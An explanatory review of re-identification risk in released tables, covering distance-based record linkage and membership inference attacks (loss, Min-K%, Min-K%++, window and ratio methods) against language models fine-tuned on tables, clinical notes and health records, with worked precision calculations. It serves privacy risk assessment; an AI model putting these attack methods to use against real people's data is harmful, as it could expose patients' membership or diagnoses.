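A simpler method, distance-based linkage, needs no probabilities. A custodian who has altered a table still has the original, and can check how many altered rows remain closest to the rows they came from. Skinner credits Nancy Spruill with what may be the first experiment of this kind. *Statistical disclosure control for numeric microdata* (2023) calls distance-based linkage one of the most widely used measures of re-identification risk and gives the usual steps. The custodian first puts all columns on a common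 scale, so that incomes in euros do not outweigh ages in years. The custodian then finds the original row closest to each released row, and counts the link as correct if the released row came from that original. The risk is the number of correct links divided by the number of rows. One can also search from each original row to the nearest released one.

Linking each row separately can understate the risk. Suppose two patients are 60 and 64, and the hospital releases their ages as 63 and 65. Both released ages are closest to 64, so the custodian links both rows to the older patient and counts one correct link out of two. An intruder who knows that each patient has exactly one released row would look for the pairing with the smallest total distance. Linking 63 to 60 and 65 to 64 gives a total of 4, while the opposite pairing gives 6, so this intruder gets both right. *Revisiting Distance-Based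 Record Linkage for Privacy-Preserving Release of Statistical Datasets* (Herranz, Nin and colleagues, 2015) builds a measure on this idea. In most of the paper's experiments, the measure gave more correct links than the classical one, sometimes many more.

The measure may also overestimate what the intruder knows, because it treats the original table as the intruder's list. A real list would contain different errors and different people. *Assessing the protection provided by misclassification-based disclosure limitation methods for survey microdata* (2010) calls this assumption unjustified and adds that such experiments may ignore the protection from sampling. The criticism is fair for surveys but weaker for hospital or tax records because, as Ritchie and Smith observe, other organisations will hold exact copies of some of the same data.

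Skinner also objects to using the overall share of correct links, because it ignores what the intruder knows about each link. If 5% of links are correct and the intruder knows which ones, the people in those links have no protection. If the share is 70% in one district and zero in another, but the intruder knows only the 5% average, a custodian who worries about the 70% district is too cautious. Skinner prefers to define the risk as the probability that a link is correct given the intruder's information, and to use experiments only to check estimates of that probability.

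### An intruder who already has the table

In *New Directions in Anonymization*, Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar (2015) deliberately assume an intruder who knows the entire original table and the entire released one, but not which released row came from which original row. They make this assumption because they consider it arbitrary to suppose that an intruder knows one column and not another. Such an intruder would learn no new diagnosis from a correct link, and Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer suggest that the motive would be to damage the custodian's reputation. This intruder represents the worst case, because a table whose rows they cannot link is safe from linkage by anyone who knows less.

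The intruder, who holds both tables, can remove much of the noise. In an example with 20 records and three numerical columns, the value 103.69 was the tenth smallest in its column. Added noise turned it into 108.18, the fourteenth smallest. The intruder replaces 108.18 with the fourteenth smallest original value, 108.21, and does the same for every other released value. Each column then contains the original values in a different order, so the intruder only has to undo the reshuffling. For each original record, the intruder looks for the reshuffled record with the closest ranks, measured by the column where the two ranks differ most.

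Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar count five correct links, four ties and eleven wrong links, but their list of links contains six correct and ten wrong. Either way, only the custodian can compute the score, because the intruder doesn't know the true pairs.

The intruder can still test whether the links are better than chance by comparing the real records with made-up ones, each built by picking one value at random from each column. The 20-record table allows 8,000 made-up records. About 60% of the real records had a match within three ranks, compared with 55% of the made-up ones. A close match in this table is therefore little evidence that a link is correct.

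By contrast, with 1,000 records and noise a hundred times weaker, about 94% of the real records had a match within five ranks, compared with about 0.1% of random combinations, so the intruder could be confident in almost any close match. A custodian can run the same test before release and add noise until it no longer distinguishes real records from random combinations.

### Possible links and correct links

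An intruder may find a released row that plausibly belongs to someone without being able to tell whether it does. *CVPL* (Khvatov and Neyman, 2026) therefore measures possible and correct links separately. A record has a possible link if at least one released row is similar enough to it, and a correct link if the most similar released row is its own.

Cluster-Vector-Projection Linkage compares only records that share an age band, region and sex. It converts each record to a list of numbers, compresses the list to the combinations of columns that vary most, and scores how similar two compressed lists are. In the main results, a score of 0.9 or more counts as a possible link. The intruder in this test also holds the original data.

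Khvatov and Neyman simulated 10,000 customers who had seen an advertisement and later bought something, and protected the table in 19 ways. Nine used k-anonymity, three added noise and seven generated synthetic rows. These are some of the results:

| Protection | Records with a possible link | Most similar row is the right one |
|---|---|---|
| k-anonymity, k = 5 | 3.2% | 0% |
| k-anonymity, k = 10 | 14.9% | 79.6% |
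| k-anonymity, k = 20 | 14.9% | 79.6% |
| Light noise | 80.3% | 94.7% |
| Heavy noise | 36.4% | 67.5% |
| Synthetic rows | about 18.5% | about 0.5% |

In the synthetic rows, nearly one customer in five had a plausible counterpart, but the best candidate was almost never the right one. An intruder could claim to identify many customers from this table, but nearly all of the claims would be false. Khvatov and Neyman consider a possible link a harm in itself, because an intruder may act on a plausible claim or use it to narrow down a group. That is reasonable, but the one-in-five figure is not a rate of re-identification.

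The k-anonymous tables remained linkable, and possible links became more common as k rose. Khvatov and Neyman attribute this increase to the larger classes. If each of k wrong candidates has a small chance p of looking similar enough to count as a possible link, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 1%, this is about 5% for k = 5 and 18% for k = 20.

The explanation does not fit the paper's results well. Extra wrong candidates should make the best candidate less reliable, but the share of correct ones rose from zero to 79.6%. The figures for k = 10 and k = 20 are also identical. The set-up may be responsible. For instance, if the age bands used for blocking do not match those in the release, some true pairs are never compared. The experiment supports the claim that a k-anonymous table can be linked, but it is poor evidence that a larger k makes linkage easier.

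Such tables can be linked because the k-anonymity settings coarsened age and region and rounded the time of purchase, but did not coarsen what people bought, where they bought it or which advertising channel had reached them. Attributes that the study did not treat as quasi-identifiers, including the timing of purchases, accounted for 60.4% of the detected risk. This is their share of the compressed scores that the method compares, so removing them would not necessarily cut the risk by 60.4%. The figure also applies only to an intruder who already knows people's shopping habits, as a retailer or payment company might.

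Khvatov and Neyman also ran the Fellegi–Sunter method on the same data. Averaged over 13 of the settings, it linked 93% of records, but only 12% to 13% of those links were correct. Their method linked 26% of records, and 32% of those links were correct. Seven of the 13 settings use synthetic data, where the Fellegi–Sunter method made no correct links. Over the other six, its precision averages 27%, against 68% for their method, so the 13-setting average understates the Fellegi–Sunter method's precision on altered tables.

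Coarsened values help explain the excess links. If the hospital publishes age as "65 or over" and one person in five on the register fits, agreement on age adds about 2.2 bits of evidence for a match instead of 6.2. Anyone who still used the 6.2-bit weight would link far too many people.

These numbers all come from one simulated dataset, and the simulation's design determines how distinctive people are. Khvatov and Neyman made the choice of advertising channel and the delay before buying depend on age and other characteristics. They also added rare products and odd shopping hours to make the test more demanding. Real customers could be more or less recognisable. Khvatov and Neyman list tests on real data as future work, and say that health or financial records may give different results.

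### Where the true matches come from

Any linkage measure needs two sets of records and a rule for comparing them, and scoring the links also requires knowing which pairs truly belong together. A custodian who adds noise to a table has all of this, because released row 8 is still an altered version of original row 8. Khvatov and Neyman used simulation so that they would know the correct matches, which they tracked by giving every simulated customer a hidden number. Without known matches, their method can still rank one form of protection against another, but nobody can tell how many of the links are right.

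*General Confidentiality and Utility Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (2020) notes that synthetic rows have no natural mapping to the original records, and suggests that an intruder could sort both files by a column and pair the rows in order. The resulting links don't establish whose row a synthetic one really is. For the simulated customers, Khvatov and Neyman report that the best synthetic candidate was the right person about 0.5% of the time, but also that the closest original record belonged to the same source individual in 81.2% of cases. Elsewhere they describe the second figure as a sign of unusual closeness, which is different from belonging to the same person. Rows written by a fine-tuned language model also lack a built-in counterpart, so anyone scoring links to them must first decide what would make a link correct.

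## What do experiments show about language models memorising table rows?

Most experiments on memorised tables use membership inference attacks, which guess from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. Whoever trained the model can check these guesses because they know which records it was trained on. A correct guess does not necessarily disclose anything about a person.

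### From token probabilities to a guess

The attacker writes a complete candidate record out as text and obtains the probability the model assigns to each token. Training on a record raises these probabilities, so unusually high ones suggest that the record was in the training data. The attacker combines the probabilities into one score and guesses "member" if the score is above a threshold.

Three common attacks calculate the score in different ways. The probabilities below are invented values for row 8 of the hospital table, with its commas left out.

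| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.5 |
| M | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.8 |
| N2 | 0.7 | −0.36 | 0.7 |
| epilepsy | 0.05 | −3.00 | −3.0 |

The loss attack averages the log-probabilities, which gives −1.94 here (a loss of 1.94). An average over a whole text can hide memorisation that is concentrated in a few improbable tokens, such as a name or a date. The Min-K% attack therefore averages only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) tried values of k from 10 to 50 on one model and chose 20. With only four tokens here, k = 25 is easier to illustrate because it selects a single token, the age, which gives a score of −3.91.

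But 82 has a low probability mainly because there are so many possible ages. Min-K%++ corrects for this by standardising each token before it selects the lowest ones. In the notation of *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026), the standardised score is

(log p − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over every token that could come next, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Suppose the model gives forty ages a probability of 0.02 each and another forty 0.005 each. Then 82 is one of the likelier ages and scores +0.5. If the model gives asthma 0.9 and epilepsy and diabetes 0.05 each, epilepsy scores −3. Min-K%++ therefore selects the diagnosis, where Min-K% selected the age.

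*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to mistake unseen text made of common words for training text. A table row made of common values could cause the same false alarm. Min-K%++ needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which closed services such as GPT-3 do not supply.

### Reading the results

AUROC is the chance that an attack scores a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so guessing gives 50%. It summarises performance across all thresholds, including those that produce too many false alarms to be useful. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. For example, they set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags 5% of records outside the training data, then report the share of training records it flags, which would also be 5% if the attack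 were guessing.

An attack can have the same AUROC in two settings but catch different shares of the training examples at a fixed false positive rate. In experiments by German and colleagues, one attack had an AUROC of 87.8% on two combinations of model and data. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 52.5% of the training examples in one and 42.9% in the other.

Both measures also leave out how rare training records are among the candidates. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data. An attack with a 50% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate correctly flags 50 of those 100 and wrongly flags 495 of the others, so about 9% of its flags are correct.

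### Three passes over a table

In July 2025, German and colleagues released Tab-MIA, a set of five data collections, and used it to attack fine-tuned models. WikiTableQuestions (WTQ), WikiSQL and TabFact contain short Wikipedia tables, with 1,290, 17,900 and 13,100 tables after filtering. The other two collections are each a single long table. Adult has 48,842 US census records, and California Housing has 20,640 housing records. German and colleagues removed duplicate tables because repetition would have made memorisation look stronger.

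They fine-tuned four openly available models on half of each collection and kept the other half for comparison. The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where the number before "B" is the approximate number of weights in billions. They trained the models with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory, for one, two or three epochs (passes through the training data).

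These are the AUROC scores of Min-K%++ against Mistral 7B, with the tables written as comma-separated values:

| Collection | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTQ | 69.7% | 88.4% | 97.7% |
| TabFact | 68.5% | 81.2% | 89.9% |
| WikiSQL | 67.5% | 80.0% | 87.8% |
| California Housing | 57.8% | 70.3% | 86.8% |
| Adult | 54.6% | 58.9% | 71.5% |

Every score rose with each epoch, and the other three models followed the same pattern. At a 5% false positive rate, the attack identified 15.4% of the WTQ training tables after one epoch and 88.2% after three. For Adult, the figures were 5.2% after one epoch, which is close to guessing, and 14.7% after three. The difference may be because Wikipedia tables are full of distinctive names and titles, while Adult mostly repeats common categories such as education and occupation.

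The models' pretraining data may have included the Wikipedia tables, but this should affect both halves of a collection equally, so it would not explain the results above. German and colleagues also attacked the models before any fine-tuning and obtained an AUROC of up to 72.0% on WTQ. This is weaker evidence of memorisation. Another language model had generated the comparison tables, so the attack may partly have distinguished real tables from artificial ones.

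Larger models were generally easier to attack. On California Housing after three epochs, Min-K%++ scored 87.8% against Llama 3.1 8B and 86.8% against Mistral 7B, but 77.2% against Llama 3.2 3B and 73.8% against Gemma 3 4B. The gap was much smaller on WikiSQL, where Gemma 3 4B reached 86.1% and Mistral 7B 87.8%. The four models differ in design and earlier training as well as size. German and colleagues give no ranges from repeated runs, so a difference of one or two points may be due to chance.

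### Is the format effect in the model or in the attack?

Besides comma-separated values, JSON and sentences, German and colleagues tested three other encoding formats. Key-value pairs put row 8 on one line as `age: 82 | sex: M | area: N2 | diagnosis: epilepsy`. Markdown puts vertical bars between the cells under a header, and HTML, the language of web pages, wraps every cell in tags. The AUROC scores for California Housing after three epochs were:

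| Encoding format | Mistral 7B, loss | Mistral 7B, Min-K% | Mistral 7B, Min-K%++ | Llama 3.1 8B, Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value pairs | 72.4% | 74.7% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| Comma-separated values | 69.7% | 84.9% | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| Markdown | 65.6% | 73.1% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Sentences | 63.7% | 65.0% | 74.9% | 56.0% |
| HTML | 61.7% | 61.7% | 50.6% | 88.9% |
| JSON | 61.4% | 61.4% | 54.5% | 54.6% |

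German and colleagues conclude that the format of the table rows changes how much a model memorises. They argue that plain formats concentrate learning on the cell values, while HTML and JSON spread it over tags and punctuation. They suggest using HTML or JSON to reduce the risk.

The table gives reasons to doubt this explanation. For Mistral 7B, the gap between the best and worst formats is 42 points with Min-K%++ but only 11 with the loss attack, although both attacks were run on the same models. With HTML, Min-K%++ did no better than guessing, yet the loss attack scored 61.7%, so the model had retained something that Min-K%++ missed. With Llama 3.1 8B, HTML had the highest Min-K%++ score of all six formats, so a custodian who chose HTML because of the Mistral result would have been badly misled about Llama.

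Part of the format effect may therefore come from how the attack computes its score, rather than from which cells the model remembers. With HTML and JSON, Min-K% had the same AUROC as the loss attack on Mistral. This would be expected if tags, brackets and column names are almost perfectly predictable, because the few uncertain tokens would then all fall within the 20% with the lowest probability, and the two attacks would rank the texts identically. With comma-separated values, more of the text is uncertain, so selecting the lowest 20% makes a difference, and Min-K% scored 15 points higher than the loss attack.

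The loss attack may not give the true size of the effect, because it is crude and could miss real differences between the models. Format does seem to have a real effect on the Wikipedia collections, where comma-separated values had the highest Min-K%++ score for every model, but the differences there are smaller. On WikiSQL with Mistral 7B, the scores ranged from 79.6% to 87.8% with Min-K%++ and from 72.2% to 75.1% with the loss attack. On Adult with the same model, the order of the formats changed again, with Markdown and HTML highest and JSON at 50.9%.

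Work on how models read tables suggests one possible mechanism. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) had three small models look up values in tables of 256 cells. They wrote each table both row by row and column by column, with each column's name beside its values. Writing row by row worked better by 42 to 54 points for tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, while writing column by column worked better by 35 to 59 points for tables with 4 rows and 64 columns. When the wide tables were written row by row, one model's answers came from the correct row 69% of the time but from the correct column only 4% of the time. Ma and colleagues conclude that models recover a relation more reliably when the text keeps its parts close together.

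If the same is true of training, a model fine-tuned on a wide comma-separated table might remember which values belong to one person but confuse the columns. This is only a conjecture, because Ma and colleagues put the tables in the prompt and did not train a model on them. It also cannot explain the largest gap in Tab-MIA, which is between JSON and key-value pairs. Both formats list the table row by row and put the column name next to every value, yet the Min-K%++ score for Mistral 7B was 54.5% with JSON and 92.6% with key-value pairs.

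An attacker may not know which format the custodian used. German and colleagues tested the effect of this by training Gemma 3 4B on one format and attacking it with another. The AUROC was 85.2% when they trained and attacked in Markdown, but fell to 68.9% when they attacked with key-value pairs and to 69.4% with comma-separated values. The dataset for this test was TabFact according to the paper's text, but WTQ according to the figure caption. The text is probably right, because the model's Markdown score elsewhere in the paper is also 85.2% on TabFact but 86.7% on WTQ.

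Averaged over all six attack formats, models trained on JSON scored 69.4% and models trained on comma-separated values scored 74.6%. A custodian would therefore gain little protection by choosing the table's format, particularly as an attacker can try all six.

A better attack can also raise the scores without any change to the model. All three attacks in Tab-MIA use only the fine-tuned model, so they cannot distinguish text that fine-tuning made probable from text that was already probable. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) compare each token's loss in the fine-tuned model with its loss in the original public model. They found that loss improved most on specialist vocabulary, which fine-tuning makes more predictable in every text of that kind, whether or not the text was in the training data. Column names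 and common values in a table would probably become more predictable in the same way.

Chen and colleagues stop these tokens from dominating the average by sliding short windows along the text. Each window counts as one vote for or against membership, however large the difference inside it. Across eleven datasets, their attack had an average AUROC of 83.9%, compared with 75.4% for the best earlier attack. At a 1% false positive rate, it identified 14.6% of the training texts, up from 5.2%. The Tab-MIA scores therefore reflect what three particular attacks can detect, and a stronger attack might find more.

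### Twenty rows at a time

No Tab-MIA score applies to a single row, because each training example was a whole table for the Wikipedia collections and a chunk of 20 rows for Adult and California Housing. The 71.5% for Adult is therefore a score for chunks of 20 people rather than for individuals. In California Housing, even a single row describes a census district rather than a person.

A chunk should be easier to recognise than a row because it contains more evidence. If each row contributes the same amount of weak, independent evidence and the attack averages over 20 rows, the signal becomes √20, or about 4.5, times larger relative to the noise. If the scores are also normally distributed, an AUROC of 71.5% for chunks corresponds to about 55% for single rows, and 92.6% corresponds to about 63%.

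These are rough illustrations, and the real figures could be higher or lower because Min-K%++ averages only selected tokens and rows in the same chunk may not be independent. Memorisation may also be uneven within a chunk. If one patient has a very unusual record, that row could supply most of the evidence and be much easier to recognise than the chunk's average score would indicate. Measuring this would require scores for individual rows, which Tab-MIA does not report.

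Some attacks score individual records, but on systems other than language models. *MIA-EPT* (2025) gives each record a membership score using synthetic tables generated by diffusion models, which produce data by gradually removing noise. The attacker trains substitute models on data whose membership is known and learns from their output what distinguishes training records. For language models, Ward and colleagues attack the synthetic rows directly, which is closer to record linkage.

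### Names that were only in the input

Membership scores do not show whether a model will write out what it has memorised. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether models would write out personal names from their training documents. The names appeared in the input text but never in the answers the models were trained to give. A hospital that trains a model to predict an outcome from a patient's record would have a similar setup, although the documents in this study were free text, not tables.

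One of Szep and colleagues' datasets contained 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to write follow-up plans from these summaries, then gave it the 50 tokens before a name and let it continue with the most probable tokens. The fine-tuned model and the original model, which had not been trained on the summaries, each completed one name correctly. When the prompt also included the first letter of the name, the original model made 25 correct completions and the fine-tuned model made 91.

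Those 91 correct completions contained only 15 different names, the same number as in the original model's 25. Over repeated runs, the fine-tuned model averaged 45.6 correct completions with a standard deviation of 25.6, so the run with 91 was unusually high. Two larger models made fewer correct completions after fine-tuning: Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83 to 48, and Gemma 3 12B from 90 to 70. A model can guess a common name from its first letter, so an extraction count can be misleading without the original model's count.

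Fine-tuning still made the smallest Llama model more confident about the names in the summaries, even though the training task never required it to write them. Leaving a patient's details out of the answers therefore does not guarantee that the model retains nothing about the patient. The number of times a name occurred in the training data was a poor predictor of how often Szep and colleagues could extract it, explaining less than 24% of the variation. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when training used a learning rate about ten times higher.

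### Tests on health records

Several experiments have tested models trained on structured health records, which resemble the hospital table more than Wikipedia tables do. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, attacked Llemr, a language model that answers questions about a patient's laboratory tests, prescriptions and other recorded events. They compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data with 10,000 others. The loss attack had an AUROC of 53.9% and identified 1.46% of the training pairs at a 1% false positive rate. Min-K%++ had an AUROC of at most 54.9%.

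This is much weaker than the Tab-MIA results, but the difference does not show that health records are harder to memorise, because a question-and-answer pair contains less text than a 20-row chunk and the training procedures also differed. The unit being scored is again not a person. One patient can be the subject of several questions, and an attacker who combined those questions might do better. Nemecek and colleagues found that rewording the questions and answers hardly changed the result, which suggests that an attacker would not need the exact wording.

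Other models take a patient's history as input in the form of a sequence of medical codes instead of ordinary text. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025), a test similar to Min-K% found no statistically significant difference between patients in the training data and other patients. The model predicted sensitive diagnoses better when the prompt contained more of a patient's history. For infectious diseases, the AUROC rose from 54.8% with only basic demographics to 74.2% with the first 50 codes.

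We would hope for better predictions from a medical model, so the rise alone is not evidence of memorisation. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, for whom the model often predicted HIV, which is a reasonable medical inference. They were more concerned about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations without an obvious reason. They propose changing a personal detail such as age and checking whether the prediction disappears. But age affects the likelihood of many illnesses, so the prediction could also change for a medical reason.

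A random label avoids this problem, because medical knowledge cannot predict it. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model on the records of 228,508 patients and added a randomly chosen label, A or B, to the end of each history. The model recovered the label from the history with an AUROC of 54.9% for training patients and 50.0% for other patients. A model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 100% on those patients, which confirms that the test can detect strong memorisation.

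The full model had therefore memorised very little about individual patients. Two other tests, on a matching model trained without the labels, support this. That model reproduced training patients' histories only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurately than other patients' histories, even with long prompts. Stibbe and colleagues also prompted it with the shortest opening of a history that distinguished a patient with depression from every other training patient. The model mentioned depression in 16.4% of its continuations for training patients and 16.8% for other patients. However, depression often appears late in a history, so some diagnoses may have come after the 1,000 tokens that the model generated.

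At least one medical model has produced stronger results. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model for three epochs on 378,035 doctors' notes that still contained patients' names. They prompted it with a patient's name and date of birth, the date of the latest visit, the doctor's name and the practice. In 95.9% of cases, the model reproduced a passage of at least 30 tokens from that patient's notes. It also recovered sensitive diagnoses with an average AUROC of 73.9%, 22 points higher than for similar patients outside the training data.

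With only public facts such as age, sex and occupation, the average AUROC was 52.8%, and the two groups did not differ. The notes differ from a de-identified table in ways that probably matter. Doctors copy text from one note to the next, so the model saw some passages about the same patient many times, and the names and dates let the attacker ask for them precisely. Much of the reproduced text was also not personal. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 36% of the reproduced tokens came from standard templates and 45% of the reproduced passages occurred in the notes of more than one patient.

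## Does detecting that a row was used in training count as disclosure?

A successful membership attack shows that a record was in the training data, but Domingo-Ferrer argues that this rarely leads to identity or attribute disclosure. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) develop this argument in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, which sets out five conditions that an attack must meet to count as a real threat.

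### Recognising a row and finding a person

In Domingo-Ferrer's example, an attacker, Alice, wants to know whether a model's training data included her neighbour Neil. Suppose Neil is 51 and lives in N1, and the hospital has fine-tuned a model on its eight-patient table. Alice runs an attack and correctly finds that the row "51,M,N1,hepatitis" was in the training data. The text of that row would be the same for any 51-year-old man in N1 with hepatitis. If ten men of that age live in N1 and two of them are in the table, the chance that Neil is one of the two is only 2/10, and he can plausibly deny being in the table.

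Domingo-Ferrer concludes that Alice can be certain that Neil is in the training data only if the data are exhaustive, meaning that they cover the whole population. But in that case, she knows he is included even without attacking the model. Jebreel and colleagues call this the membership paradox.

If Alice knows that Neil is a patient, she can still infer that he has hepatitis, because both rows that match him, 4 and 5, list it. Rows 1 to 3 match a 34-year-old woman from N1 but list two different illnesses, so Alice couldn't tell which one the woman has, even if the attack recognised all three as training rows. Alice can be certain of a confidential value only if all the matching rows share it. Jebreel and colleagues call this condition "uniqueness" of the confidential attribute, which is a confusing name because a class of a hundred patients meets it if all of them have hepatitis.

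Both parts of the argument come from older work on published tables. Agencies create the kind of doubt Alice has about Neil when they release only a random sample, and Domingo-Ferrer cites a 1990 result by Skinner that this protection grows as the sample gets smaller. Her doubt about the woman's illness comes from l-diversity. A hospital could apply both methods to its fine-tuning data by taking a random sample of its patients and coarsening rows 4 and 5 until their class includes another diagnosis.

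### Does the table have to cover everyone?

To be certain about Neil, Alice does not need a table that covers the whole population. It only has to include everyone who could be mistaken for him. Let F be the number of people whom the row could describe, as far as Alice knows, and f the number of them in the training table. If each of the F people is equally likely to be in the table, then

chance that Neil was in the data = chance that the row was in the data × f/F

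An exhaustive table makes f equal to F for every class, but Alice needs them to be equal only for Neil's class. For a population unique whose row is in the table, f and F are both 1. If only one 82-year-old man lived in N2, instead of the forty assumed earlier, anyone who correctly recognised row 8 would know whose it was, even if the table covered only 1% of the population. Requiring exhaustive data is therefore too strict for population uniques, who are the main concern of disclosure control.

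Alice must also know that nobody else fits. She could check a population register, or estimate how likely this is from how common each value is. Someone with an unusual combination of values can be a nearly certain match even in a small sample. For example, if the sample covers 10% of the population and only 0.05 people are expected to share a combination, the Poisson formula for population uniqueness gives a probability of e^(−0.9 × 0.05), or about 0.96, that a sample-unique row with that combination is also unique in the population.

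The number of such people grows with the number of columns, and detailed transplant records may single out almost everyone. Jebreel and colleagues object that an attack is contrived if it assumes the attacker knows too much about the target. The objection is serious because Alice has to write out a whole row to test whether it was used in training. If she already knows every value in Neil's row, she can learn only that he was in the data.

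However, if Alice doesn't know the value in one column, she can try each possible value in turn. Domingo-Ferrer describes an attacker testing the target's record once with AIDS as the disease, once with cancer, and so on. The membership paradox does not apply to this attack, because Alice can know that Neil is a patient without knowing which complete row is his.

Suppose Alice knows that a certain man is in the hospital table and considers the four diagnoses equally likely. Suppose her attack flags 42.9% of true rows and 5% of false ones, the rates German and colleagues measured for whole tables in one of their experiments. If it flags the version of his row with epilepsy and none of the other three, the probability that he has epilepsy rises from 25% to about 83%. This calculation treats the four tests as independent, which probably overstates how much Alice learns. The false versions differ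 from the true row in a single value, so the model may give them similar probabilities, and Jebreel and colleagues cite evidence that attacks often mistake similar records for training records.

### Five conditions for a real threat

Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 influential attacks, whose inventors had tested them in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. The table lists the five conditions and how many cases met each. A model is overfitted if it does much better on its training data than on new data.

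| Condition | Threshold | Cases that met it |
|---|---|---|
| The data could disclose something sensitive | Exhaustive data, one confidential value among matching rows, and plausible attacker knowledge | None, as no dataset was exhaustive |
| The model is not overfitted | Training accuracy at most 10 percentage points above test accuracy | 10 of the 37 with enough information |
| The model is good enough to deploy | Test accuracy within 5% of the best known result | 12 of the 50 with enough information |
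| The attack is reliable | False positive rate near zero, and at least 95% of flags correct | 16 of 61 |
| The attack is affordable | At most one extra model to train, and moderate other costs | 5 of the 13 attacks |

No attack met all of the last four conditions at once on any dataset. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that defences such as differential privacy often reduce a model's accuracy for little benefit.

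They judge reliability by precision, the share of flagged records that really were in the training data. With TPR for the true positive rate, FPR for the false positive rate and p for the share of candidates that are training records, the formula is

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

They set p at 10% because most of the people an attacker might check will not be in the data. German and colleagues obtained their 42.9% true positive rate, at a 5% false positive rate, by using Min-K%++ against Mistral 7B after three epochs on WikiSQL tables. If 100 of 1,000 candidate tables came from the training data, this attack would correctly flag about 43 tables and wrongly flag 45. Its precision would be about 49%, far below the required 95%.

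The calculation is the same as for record linkage, with the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate (TPR/FPR) in place of m/u. Here the ratio is 8.6, or about 3.1 bits of evidence. To get from a 10% prior to 95% precision, an attack needs a ratio of 171, or 7.4 bits. At a 5% false positive rate, even an attack that caught every training table would reach only 69% precision, so a result at that rate cannot show that an attack meets the 95% standard. To show that, researchers have to report the true positive rate at false positive rates below about 0.6%.

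*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports results at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its attack uses only the tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. For each one, it compares the correct token's log-probability in the fine-tuned model and in the original public model, then divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases. Training on a text raises the probability of the tokens that the model predicts badly, so a high ratio suggests that the text was in the training data. The table below applies the precision formula to the paper's results for Llama-2 7B fine-tuned on news articles, and to the WikiSQL result.

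| Experiment | TPR | FPR | Precision if p = 50% | Precision if p = 10% | Precision if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German and colleagues, tables, QLoRA | 42.9% | 5% | 90% | 49% | 8% |
| Ilić and colleagues, news, LoRA | 4.3% | 0.1% | 98% | 83% | 30% |
| Ilić and colleagues, news, full fine-tuning | 98.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

With full fine-tuning, the attack exceeds 95% precision at the 10% prior. It takes little compute because it trains no extra models and runs each candidate text only once through the fine-tuned model and once through the original. Ilić and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on separate validation text, as a careful developer would, so they did not overfit their models on purpose. Overfitting probably still contributes, because in a related experiment the attack became more successful as the gap between training loss and test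 loss grew.

These results may not carry over to tables. The news texts were 128 tokens long, and many table rows are shorter. When Ilić and colleagues tested texts of varying length, those the attack wrongly flagged as training data averaged 94 tokens, while all texts from outside the training data averaged 363. False alarms could therefore be more common for single rows.

The review by Jebreel and colleagues covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and leaves language models to future work. One reason they give is that a language model's training data are not a single specific dataset, so conditions on the data are hard to check. That is true of the general text used in pre-training, but a hospital that fine-tunes a model on one table does have a specific dataset and can check each class for coverage and diversity. Domingo-Ferrer also accepts, citing a 2024 study, that fine-tuned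 language models are far more vulnerable than pre-trained ones, on which attacks barely beat guessing. The poor record of attacks on classifiers is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned language model is safe, although the conditions are still a useful checklist.

### How sure does an intruder have to be?

Jebreel and colleagues require 95% precision because at lower precision a person can plausibly deny having been in the data. They concede that less certain inferences may give an attacker leads to investigate. An insurer or employer could also act on such a lead without investigating it, and deniability doesn't help a person who never gets the chance to reply. For example, if an attack raises the probability that an applicant was in a hospital's data from 10% to 49%, the applicant may be harmed even if the guess is wrong.

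The risk normally accepted in disclosure control is much lower than a 95% rule allows. Ontario's guidelines set the acceptable probability of re-identification at 5% to 9%, while a 95% rule would count a table with classes of two as safe, even though an intruder would be right half the time. Ontario's limit is the most risk a custodian should accept, whereas the 95% figure is a level of proof. A correct guess about membership also usually reveals less than a correct re-identification, which is a good reason to accept more risk when membership is harmless, but does not justify using 95% for every table.

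Both papers accept that revealing membership is harmful if everyone in the training data has the same illness. Fine-tuning tables are often like this because organisations assemble them for a narrow task, such as predicting kidney transplant failure. In such a table, l-diversity cannot help because there are no patients with other conditions to mix in. The only protection left is that people outside the table might match the same row, which is unlikely for detailed records.

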